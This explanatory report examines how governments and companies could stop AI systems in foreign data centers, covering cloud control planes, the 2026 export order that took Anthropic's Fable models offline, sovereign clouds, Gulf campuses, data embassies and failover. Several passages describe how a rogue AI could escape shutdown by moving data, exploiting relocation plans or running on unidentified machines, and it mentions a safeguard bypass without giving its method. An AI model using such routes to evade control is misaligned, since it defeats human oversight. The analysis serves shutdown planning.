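Closing the campus would also cut off people who use its AI. Haranas includes outages of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini among the ten biggest cloud outages of 2026, alongside failures of banking and email. A company may have built one of these models into its customer service or software, and its customers may not know they depend on an AI company. There is no good estimate of what losing a major AI service for a day would cost, and the cost will rise as companies replace staff who could have done the work by hand.

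Users can recover from the loss of an AI model more easily than from the loss of their data. A business can switch to a rival's model or an older version, whereas South Korean officials had no other copy of their G-Drive files. However, the replacement has to be good enough for the task, tested in advance, and supported by spare chips. When one of Google's three London zones failed, the work that moved to the other two overloaded parts of them, and a rival AI company would face a similar surge if a campus the size of Abilene closed.

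## Can a government reach data centers abroad through the companies that run them?

A home state can often stop machines in another country within hours by ordering a company on its own territory to switch them off. In June 2026 the US government cut off users worldwide from two AI models with a single letter. This method works only if the company obeys and its headquarters has a working connection to the foreign site. Several governments are trying to weaken it because they fear the US will use it against them.

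### From headquarters to the foreign machine

Suppose the US government wants Amazon to stop a tenant's AI system in Frankfurt. Officials serve the order on the company's lawyers in Seattle, and staff there mark the tenant's account as suspended. That change travels over Amazon's private network to the control plane in Frankfurt, which stops accepting the tenant's passwords and keys and sends a command to the software on each physical machine to stop the tenant's virtual servers. The details differ between cloud companies, but nobody in the German building has to do anything, and the technicians there might notice only a drop in the site's power use.

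The weak point of this approach is the data center's connection to headquarters, which a host state could order local staff to cut if it wanted to protect the site. Cloud companies design their regions to run independently, so that a fault in one doesn't stop the others. The machines would therefore probably keep computing, as AWS's virtual servers did during the outage of October 2025.

Some companies have no such software. Equinix, an American company with data centers in dozens of countries, mostly rents out floor space, power and network links to customers who bring their own machines. To stop a customer, Equinix's headquarters would have to tell employees at the site to turn off the power. Those employees are subject to the host state's law, and its police can arrest them.

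### Orders for data and orders to stop

American law on foreign data centers grew out of a drug investigation in which federal agents obtained a warrant in 2013 for a Microsoft customer's emails. Microsoft, which stored the emails in Dublin, refused to hand them over, and a court held it in contempt. In 2016 a federal appeals court sided with Microsoft. According to the case summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), the appeals court reasoned that Congress had not meant the warrant law to apply abroad, and that the law's purpose was to protect the privacy of users, whose messages in this case were in Ireland.

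Congress ended the dispute in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, before the Supreme Court could decide it. A provider must now "preserve, backup, or disclose" data in its possession, custody or control, whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) presents this as an ordinary rule. More than 60 countries belong to a cybercrime convention that requires them to have a similar power over companies in their territory, and Australia, Brazil, France and Ireland are among the countries that claim such a power.

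The CLOUD Act covers preserving, backing up and disclosing data, but it gives the government no power to stop a service. An order to shut down machines in Dublin would need another legal basis, such as sanctions or export controls. It would also face the argument Microsoft won with in 2016, because American courts presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless Congress has clearly said it does. In that case, which concerned emails, the government could reply that Microsoft would be disclosing the messages in the United States. That reply would be weaker for a shutdown, because even if an employee typed the command in Seattle, nearly all of the effect would be in Ireland. A shutdown statute meant to cover foreign sites should therefore say so as plainly as the CLOUD Act does.

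The Act also provides a way to handle conflicts between countries' laws, which shutdown orders lack. It lets the United States make agreements with other governments in which each side removes its legal barriers to the other's data orders in serious criminal cases. Britain and Australia have signed such agreements. The law firm Shearman & Sterling notes that a company can also challenge a data order that would make it break foreign law. The Justice Department concedes that without an agreement, a company may have to choose which country's law to break. No government has made a comparable agreement about switching off computers.

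### China's rules

China claims similar authority over its own companies' data. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and its Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police or security agencies need data. The text of the intelligence law sets no territorial limit, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. The Data Security Law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official approval.

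Neither law expressly deals with stopping a service abroad, but the Chinese government may not need one that does. It can threaten a company's licences, its access to state contracts or the freedom of its executives, and a Chinese company is much less likely than an American one to defeat its government in court. There is no well-known case of the Chinese government ordering a Chinese cloud company to switch off machines in another country, so how the host state would react is guesswork.

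A government can also act through the companies that rent a data center's chips. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia controls its model from China, so the Chinese government could tell it to stop the model without involving the Malaysian data center. This works only while the developer still controls the model.

### How much computing US companies run abroad

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how far the US government could reach data centers abroad through the companies that run them. In mid-2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries: whether it had any "sovereign compute" projects, such as data centers or supercomputers. When that gave no clear answer, they searched Google and trade databases. They checked the sources by hand and recorded 26 facts about each project. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123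 countries outside the United States, with about $360 billion of recorded investment.

Few projects publish how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. This assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of computing everywhere, although land costs, labour costs and bulk discounts vary.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
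|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company (including inside China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company from the host state | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The US share of investment is much larger than the US share of projects because American companies tend to run the largest sites. The US share would be about 75% if the projects without an identified operator followed the same pattern as the rest, but they may well not. Many of them are planned sites that had not announced an operator, and others could belong to local firms that foreign journalists don't write about.

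The study combines its 48% figure for American companies' share abroad with the Synergy Research Group's figure of 54% for capacity inside the United States, and concludes that Washington could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world total. The share is probably higher for AI. Epoch AI puts 72% of AI chips in the United States and 10% in China. If American companies operate none of the chips in China and 56% of those in other foreign countries, Washington could claim jurisdiction over about 82% of the total.

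That figure measures legal claims, and American headquarters could stop a smaller share of the machines. The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran a building or sold cloud services from it. Their list includes Equinix, which has no command it can send to stop most customers' machines. The data also ends in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the AI building boom, and includes little about China, where projects are often secret.

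The reach of the US and Chinese governments also varies by country. US companies were the only identified operators, by investment, in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were in eight, including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh. But in India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, the study found more than $10 billion in projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. It would be up to the host state to act against an AI running in one of those projects.

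### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 to the public. Fable used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws and which Anthropic offered only to selected partners. Fable had stronger safeguards against such use, but researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of them. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive raised the problem with the White House on 11 June, during a call about something else.

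On Friday 12 June, government officials first spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company told Axios that a caller at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, but gave no details of the threat. The models were still up when the deadline passed.

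Anthropic received a formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, because the "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night to point out that the letter amounted to taking the models offline, Lutnick answered that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

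David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. It later reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

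On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos restriction. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and a share of its computing power for testing.

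Lawyers doubted that the order was valid. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to control emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for applying that rule to all foreigners worldwide. The Commerce Department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under the law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), was less dismissive and thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. He considered model weights the clearest case, since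 they are the technology itself.

On that reasoning, export law might fit a model running in a foreign data center better than it fitted Fable's users, because the company would have had to send the weights abroad. But a rule about exporting technology doesn't obviously require a company to switch off a model it has already exported lawfully.

The episode shows that a government can get a widely used model withdrawn worldwide in under five hours, without police or the consent of any other state. The withdrawal also covered people who used the models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The officials needed a legal order, because Anthropic had turned down their urgent request that afternoon. A government without the legal power to issue one might have waited much longer.

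It was an easy case in most other respects. Nobody had stolen the weights, the software carried out the commands of Anthropic's engineers, and no host state tried to keep the models running. The order didn't require the computing to stop, so American citizens at Anthropic could lawfully have gone on using both models. A rogue AI running inside the company with no foreign users would not have been an export problem. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights could also have kept some of the foreign researchers needed for the repair away from the model.

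### Cutting off customers abroad

American companies had cut off foreign customers before this, usually with less public attention. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

Who disconnected him is still in dispute. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denies that the company ended services to the court, according to Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. A narrower statement from Microsoft in Denmark refers to a process "that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and adds that services to the court as a whole never stopped. A Microsoft director then told British MPs that the court, "not Microsoft", had made the decision, and the company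 later asked Parliament to correct that evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Whoever disconnected him, one person at an international organisation in the Netherlands lost his account because of an American sanction, and the Dutch authorities had no part in it.

Two months after that report, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. The EU had sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and its staff lost their email and other Microsoft tools a few days later, although neither Indian nor American law required Microsoft to suspend them. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft was withholding data and software it had paid for. Microsoft restored the service before the end of the month and said it was talking to the EU about keeping it going. Nayara had meanwhile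 moved its email to an Indian provider, so even a company caught by surprise could replace a simple service within days.

In the case closest to stopping a program in a foreign data center, Microsoft acted without a government order. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its own billing and business records, without reading the customer's files, and found evidence that the Israeli defence ministry was using storage in the Netherlands as well as AI services. It then disabled the subscriptions involved. So a cloud company can identify a suspicious customer from its own records. But this review took about six weeks, and the Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. An AI that read such an article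 could also move its data before the company finished its review.

### Sovereign clouds

Foreign politicians took the Anthropic order as a warning about their own dependence. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, who said that the United States held a real kill switch over essential technologies and was willing to use it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, thought nobody had done anything wrong but called on countries to "build out and diversify". Businesses reacted too. Alex Stamos, a security executive, told The Verge that companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with non-American suppliers of models whose weights anyone can download. Each use of this power therefore gives customers a reason to move out of its range, and a downloaded model has no headquarters that could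 withdraw it. (Britain, for its part, has proposed powers of its own over foreign AI companies.)

Many European governments want sovereign clouds, which are cloud services designed so that a foreign government cannot read the data or stop the machines. The term covers very different arrangements. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. It has a German parent company, staff who live in the EU, and separate systems for accounts and billing, and Amazon designed it to keep working if it loses contact with the rest of the world. Amazon's headquarters in Seattle therefore has no simple way to reach the software that manages the cloud. But Amazon still owns it, and an American court could order Amazon to instruct its German subsidiary, whose managers would then have to decide whether to comply.

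A second approach is to hand the control plane to a local company that runs American software under licence. In France, Orange and Capgemini run Microsoft's software through their company Bleu, and Thales offers Google's through S3NS. China has required a similar arrangement for years. A Chinese firm, 21Vianet, operates Microsoft's cloud there, and Chinese partners operate Amazon's. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that customers can take data out of the exclusive reach of American law by changing how a cloud is managed. The CLOUD Act applies to data that a provider possesses or controls, so a provider that has truly given up control has no data to hand over under the Act.

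From 2016, Microsoft offered a German cloud in which a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary controlled access to the data. Microsoft stopped taking new customers for it in 2018 and closed it in 2021, because customers wanted the features and prices of the ordinary cloud.

Local operation removes the home state's ability to stop the machines the same day, but it leaves slower kinds of dependence in place. Bleu needs Microsoft's security updates, and without them its service would become unsafe over months. In the study of 775 projects, every AI project that disclosed its graphics chips used American designs.

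That loss matters if the danger is an escaped AI. Today Germany and the United States could act independently against an AI in an American company's Frankfurt data center, Germany by using its police and the United States by using the control plane. In a fully sovereign cloud, only Germany could act quickly. This is better if the main worry is an arbitrary order from Washington and German officials would notice the problem and respond well, but worse if those officials had never practised responding and the only people who understood the system were abroad.

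### Blocking laws and promises to resist

Other countries have tried to forbid companies from obeying foreign orders. The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 bars European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran. After the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, Telekom Deutschland ended the phone and internet contracts of the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. Telekom's parent company earned about half of its revenue in the United States. In 2021 the EU's top court ruled that the ban applied even though no American official had ordered Telekom to end the contracts, and that a German court could declare the termination void. But the German court also had to consider whether forcing Telekom to continue the service would cause it disproportionate losses.

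A company with large American interests usually has more to fear from the US government than from the EU. A criminal violation of US export controls can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. A 1968 French law that forbids giving certain business information to foreign authorities carries a maximum of six months in prison and, for a company, a fine of €90,000. The EU statute also applies only to the American laws on its list, which doesn't include the export controls used against Anthropic.

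In April 2025 Microsoft promised to fight any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary, and to write this commitment into its contracts with European governments. It also said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost in court. These commitments offer meaningful protection against an order that is slow to take effect or legally doubtful. They would help less against one like Lutnick's, which took effect at once, because a company that sues normally has to obey the order until a judge suspends it. A company also cannot guarantee that it will win. In June 2025 Microsoft's legal director in France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the US government would never obtain French citizens' data without France's agreement.

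Such promises could also obstruct a justified shutdown. If an AI had taken over part of a European cloud region and the US government ordered Microsoft to shut the region down, the contracts might require the company to challenge the order in court first. An exception for emergencies in which the host state agrees to the shutdown would easily solve this.

### When two governments give opposite orders

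A Canadian case shows how two states can place conflicting legal demands on a company. In 2024 Canadian police obtained an order for customer data that the French company OVH kept on servers in France, Britain and Australia, and served it on OVH's Canadian subsidiary. French officials warned that handing over the data outside official channels would break a 1968 French law, and OVH proposed that the police ask France for it. In September 2025 an Ontario judge ordered the company to comply anyway, and OVH challenged the ruling. The dispute had already lasted more than a year, and OVH faced punishment in one country or the other.

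An AI emergency would not leave a year for argument, so the outcome would depend more on who could physically act. If the host state wants an AI stopped and the home state wants it running, the host state has the stronger position at the site. Its police can cut the power, while the home state can only threaten the company afterwards. But the company could move the work to another country before the police arrived.

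If the home state wants the AI stopped and the host state wants it running, the company can send the stop command before the host state reacts. To prevent that, the host state would have to cut the link to headquarters first, then persuade or compel local engineers to keep the site going without the owner's passwords, encryption keys or spare parts. Preparation makes this much easier. If a local company already runs the control plane, the home state has no way to deliver a stop command. It would have to rely on withholding software updates and replacement hardware, or on any conditions it had attached to the export of the chips, and the AI would keep running in the meantime.

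## How do cross-border data center deals divide control?

In a typical cross-border data center deal, the host state provides the land and electricity, while foreign companies provide the chips, software and AI models. Either side can stop the computing without the other's help, though each can also obstruct the other. A few states have promised not to enter or search certain data centers on their territory. These promises have exceptions for emergencies, but no host state is known to have used such an exception against its guest's wishes.

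### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The best-known cross-border deal is for the UAE–US AI Campus. President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended its unveiling in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the site will cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of capacity, roughly six times what Abilene's computing equipment can draw. The Emirati AI company G42 is building the campus and will run it with American partners. The deal reserves the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

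The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster with a planned cost of $30 billion. G42 is paying for the buildings, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, according to the business news site Verdict. Nvidia supplies the GB300 chips and Cisco supplies the networking and security equipment, as Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE* reports.

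Ownership of the chips is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported that the first American licence under the deal covered only chips that American companies would operate. G42 then got its own approval in November 2025. Its chief executive said in January that the first deliveries would go into Stargate UAE, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026).

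*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that the two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts were complete. They are entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before regular use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. A year earlier, the head of an Abu Dhabi state investment fund had expected this phase to be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). At Abilene's power use per chip, 200 megawatts could power nearly 100,000 chips. G42's November approval covered only 35,000, so filling the buildings will probably require chips covered by other approvals.

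The rest of the campus may never occupy a single site. After the Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers, officials began planning a network of sites across the country, some underground or inside mountains, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 says work is going ahead as planned. With the sites spread out, police would have to act in many places, and the extra backup power under consideration would let each site run longer after a utility cut it off. But spreading out the sites could also make a shutdown easier on the grid. At full capacity the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, and suddenly disconnecting it all could cause a blackout.

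### Who could switch off Stargate UAE

The UAE has the physical means of stopping the cluster, and American companies have most of the software means:

| Layer | Who controls it | Who could stop it | Who could get in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | G42, under Emirati law | Emirati police, G42's staff | Site staff who refuse to help |
| Power | Abu Dhabi's state-controlled power companies; site staff for backup power | The utility, then site staff | Whoever keeps the backup power running |
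| Chips | G42 or the American operators | Technicians in the halls | G42 or the UAE, by keeping technicians out |
| Control plane | OpenAI and Oracle | Their staff, including those in the United States | The UAE, by cutting the link to headquarters |
| Models | OpenAI, for its own models | OpenAI | Anyone with a stolen copy |

G42 is unlikely to resist the Emirati government, because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls the company, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. If the UAE wanted to stop an AI, the people who know the buildings best would probably help its police. The United States could object or threaten to withhold future chips, but it has no lawful way to keep the police out.

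If the United States wanted an AI stopped, it could order OpenAI and Oracle to act through their headquarters. This would probably work unless the UAE had prepared to run the cluster without them. G42 also has its own computing clusters elsewhere in the UAE, and a stolen model running on one of those might be out of reach of any American control plane. The United States would then need the Emirati government's help.

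### The conditions on the chips

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centers in return for advanced chips, according to The Straits Times. G42 had already removed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The chips came with security rules that the two countries call the Regulated Technology Environment. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* lists regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments. These rules also govern the chips that the United States approved for G42 in November 2025, according to *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a company press release published by AAP.

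In February 2026, US Undersecretary of State Jacob Helberg told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system for American officials. According to TNW, officials could use the system to confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of US export rules. Such a system might reveal a hidden Chinese customer, but it would be less likely to reveal that an approved customer's AI was out of control, because the customer on record would still be an approved one.

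The United States then removed much of the licensing. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that took effect on 10 July, lets Emirati government agencies receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The exemption also covers G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department gives further notice. To keep it, they must become US companies by then or apply again.

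Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the rule gave away American oversight for little in return. Chips that no longer need a licence are also free of licence conditions, including limits on remote use from China. The article concludes that the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. The rule keeps other restrictions, such as those on military uses and prohibited users. G42 also has a strong reason to keep its monitoring system running until April, since it wants the approval renewed. But American officials would be relying on that incentive, which is weaker than a condition they can enforce.

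The rule does not define what it means to become a US company, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. A sale could give the United States direct authority over the company that owns the buildings, as well as over the companies that run the chips, but it would not affect the UAE's police powers or its control of the grid.

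### Humain in Saudi Arabia

The United States has more control over the future chip supply of Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up in 2025. The July rule did not extend to Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs licences, and the Commerce Department can attach conditions to each one. In November 2025, Humain and G42 each received approval for chips equivalent to 35,000 GB300s. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reports that both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

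Humain received at least some of Nvidia's advanced chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services reportedly use them, according to Just Security. That is far short of the 600,000 chips over three years that the company had announced. Where Humain runs the machines itself, no American operator has a control plane that can stop them. The United States could refuse Humain's next order, but it would have little direct control over the chips Humain already has. American companies can stop the machines at Stargate UAE, even though the approved buyers no longer need a licence for new ones.

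### What a supplier can do after delivery

Export controls are strongest before the chips leave the supplier. If G42's approval expires in April, it will need a licence to receive new chips, but the rule will not shut down the chips it has already installed. The rule also covers transfers within the UAE, so G42 would need a licence to pass its chips to an unapproved Emirati company.

Withholding spare parts would weaken a cluster slowly. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed permanently each year and the owner could not replace them, the cluster would still have about 73% (0.9³) of its original chips after three years. Losing the rest would seriously hurt a company competing to train the best model, but it would matter little to a rogue AI that needs a few hundred chips. The owner could also take parts from some machines to repair others.

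Chips also depend on software from the manufacturer. Without updates, a cluster might be unable to run newer AI programs, but its existing software would keep working. The July rule's licensing list includes some software and technical knowledge, but these categories appear mainly to cover designing and making chips, so the United States might need another legal basis, such as sanctions, to stop routine updates.

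American lawmakers have proposed making chips report where they are. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a means of verifying their location. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Signals travel through optical cable at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most

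*d* = 200*t*/2 = 100*t* kilometers away.

If a server gets a reply from the chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometers of it. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem nearer only by stealing the chip's secret key or using a link faster than cable. A circle of that size around Abu Dhabi includes part of southern Iran, so inspectors would need several servers to confirm which country the chip was in.

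In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software for checking a chip's location. Such checks could show that chips had left an approved site, which would help a government find the hardware an escaped AI might be using. But they don't show what the chips are computing, and they can't turn a chip off. Nvidia has opposed adding a remote shutoff, arguing in August 2025 that hackers could misuse it. Foreign buyers might also refuse chips that another government could disable.

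### When the host promises to stay out

A data embassy is a data center in one country that an agreement places under another country's law. Estonia wanted one after cyberattacks in 2007 disrupted its government and banks. The *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017) covers a dedicated space in Luxembourg for copies of Estonian state records. Monaco opened a similar data embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

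The agreement makes Estonia's premises inviolable, which means that Luxembourg's authorities may not search or seize them. Luxembourg officials, including police, may enter only with the approval of Estonia's representative. Estonia's equipment is immune from all legal process, its data have the protection of state archives, and Luxembourg may not restrict its communications. But Luxembourg's government told its parliament that the site is not legally an embassy and that the agreement gives no immunity to people.

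Luxembourg may presume that Estonia agrees to entry "in case of fire or other emergencies" that require immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. The 1961 treaty on embassies has no such exception, although the 1963 treaty on consulates has a similar one. Luxembourg could reasonably argue that an AI attacking hospitals from the protected room was such an emergency. Estonia could answer that the clause covers only physical dangers inside the building. Luxembourg would find it even harder to justify entry if the AI was only copying itself to other servers.

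Cutting the power from outside would not violate the ban on entry, but would probably still break the agreement, because Luxembourg must provide the premises in full working condition. International law can excuse a state for breaking an obligation when this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. A tribunal would decide later whether Luxembourg had met that test. The agreement gives the two countries two months just to choose their arbitrators, and ending the agreement takes 24 months. In an emergency, Luxembourg's best option would be to call the Estonian government, which is friendly and would probably agree.

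Bahrain used ordinary legislation instead of a treaty. Its *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Ministry of Legal Affairs, 2018) gives a foreign customer's home courts and authorities exclusive jurisdiction over the customer's content in a designated data center. Content includes software, data and the results of computations, so it would cover a foreign company's AI model and everything the model produced. Bahraini authorities help enforce a foreign order only if it is final and cannot be appealed, so enforcement would be too slow in an emergency.

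But the decree does not make any premises inviolable or forbid the police to enter. Bahrain could therefore argue that it was turning off a building, which remains under Bahraini law, without making any order about the content. The customer could reply that switching off a running model is plainly a decision about the model, and the decree's text does not settle the question. The decree applies only to countries and data centers that Bahrain's cabinet has designated. When Fawcett, Jhala and Osman examined the decree in *Diplomatic immunity for data* (undated), the cabinet had designated none. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026) names Switzerland as one country whose law can now apply.

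Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law is the only one of the three written with AI in mind. It would create three kinds of data center, called hubs. According to *KSA* (O'Connell, 2025), a foreign government would run a private hub with immunities similar to an embassy's, and Saudi authorities could enter it only for critical threats such as a fire or a national emergency. An approved operator would run an extended hub on a foreign government's behalf. In a virtual hub, a local company would host foreign customers' content under the law of the customers' country.

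For virtual hubs, Saudi Arabia's draft AI hub law lets the kingdom act if it reasonably considers that the hosting could be a harmful act against itself "or any other state", according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. This is the most useful of these clauses against a rogue AI, because Saudi Arabia could act even if all the victims were abroad. The protection for private hubs would depend on treaties that Saudi Arabia has yet to negotiate. The public consultation closed in May 2025, and a year later ComplexDiscovery still described the law as a draft.

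| | Estonia in Luxembourg | Bahrain | Saudi Arabia (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the host gives up | Entry, search, seizure and control of communications | Jurisdiction over foreign customers' content | Depends on the type of hub |
| May police enter in an emergency? | Yes, for fire and similar dangers | The decree does not forbid entry | Private hubs: yes, for fire or a national emergency |
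| How long protection lasts after the host ends it | 24 months | 120 days | At least 120 days |

None of these texts explains who decides that an AI has caused an emergency, or what evidence is needed. In May 2026 the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain published a model framework for such agreements. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary, it recommends strong encryption, so that the host cannot read the guest's data, and tested plans for moving the work to another site. Both are sensible protections against a prying or unreliable host. But encryption would also make it harder for the host to see that an AI was misbehaving, and an AI that had taken over the guest's accounts might use the relocation plan to escape. The framework also calls for incident procedures and AI safety evaluations, which could include a shutdown drill.

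### Data centers in orbit

Hardware in space would have no host state. Several companies want to put data centers in orbit, where solar power is almost constant. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025, and SpaceX asked American regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. That state could order the operator to turn off a satellite, but it could not send police to the satellite if the operator refused or had lost control. Other governments could close ground stations or deny access to radio frequencies in their territory. The satellites would be isolated only if no other country let them connect, and even then their chips could keep computing on solar power.

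### Does dividing control make a shutdown more likely?

Dividing control between two governments should make an AI's shutdown more likely if either can act alone, but less likely if both must agree. An AI at Stargate UAE needs both Emirati electricity and machines that American companies run, so losing either would stop it there. Suppose each government independently has a 60% chance of acting in time. The chance that at least one acts is then 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If the deal required both to agree, the chance of a shutdown would fall to 0.6², or 36%.

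The 84% figure assumes that the two governments would act independently, which is optimistic. Both want the campus to succeed, and each might assume that the other was watching for trouble. Just Security also points to financial ties between Trump's family and Sheikh Tahnoun through a cryptocurrency company, though TNW notes that there has been no finding of improper conduct. Shared interests like these could make both governments slow to act in the same emergency, and the real figure would then be closer to 60% than to 84%.

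A government could also obstruct a shutdown without a formal veto. It could withhold information about what is running, keep the other government's technicians out, or give the operator time to move the work abroad. Data embassies carry the greatest risk of this, because the host gives up some of its power to act and the guest has no police at the site. If the guest's staff have lost control of the machines, there may be nobody with both the legal right and the practical means to shut them down.

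Negotiators could reduce this risk while still protecting data. An agreement could define loss of control of an AI as an emergency and let the host cut the power from outside the protected room. The guest would keep its encryption keys, so the host could stop the machines without reading anything on them.

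## Can one government stop an AI that runs in several countries?

One government can stop an AI that runs in several countries if the developer or the cloud companies still control every copy and obey that government. Once copies run on unidentified machines, even states with 99% of the world's computing capacity would probably miss some. Those states could still make the AI much weaker, which may matter more than eliminating every copy.

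### How work moves between sites

AWS has 39 cloud regions, each with at least three availability zones. The zones in a region are within 100 kilometers of one another, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). A customer who wants protection from accidents keeps copies of a program and its data in several zones or regions. Software called a load balancer sends each request to one of the copies and checks every few seconds that each copy is still responding. When one stops responding, the load balancer sends its requests to the others. This process, called automatic failover, works the same way whether a cable broke or a police officer opened a circuit breaker.

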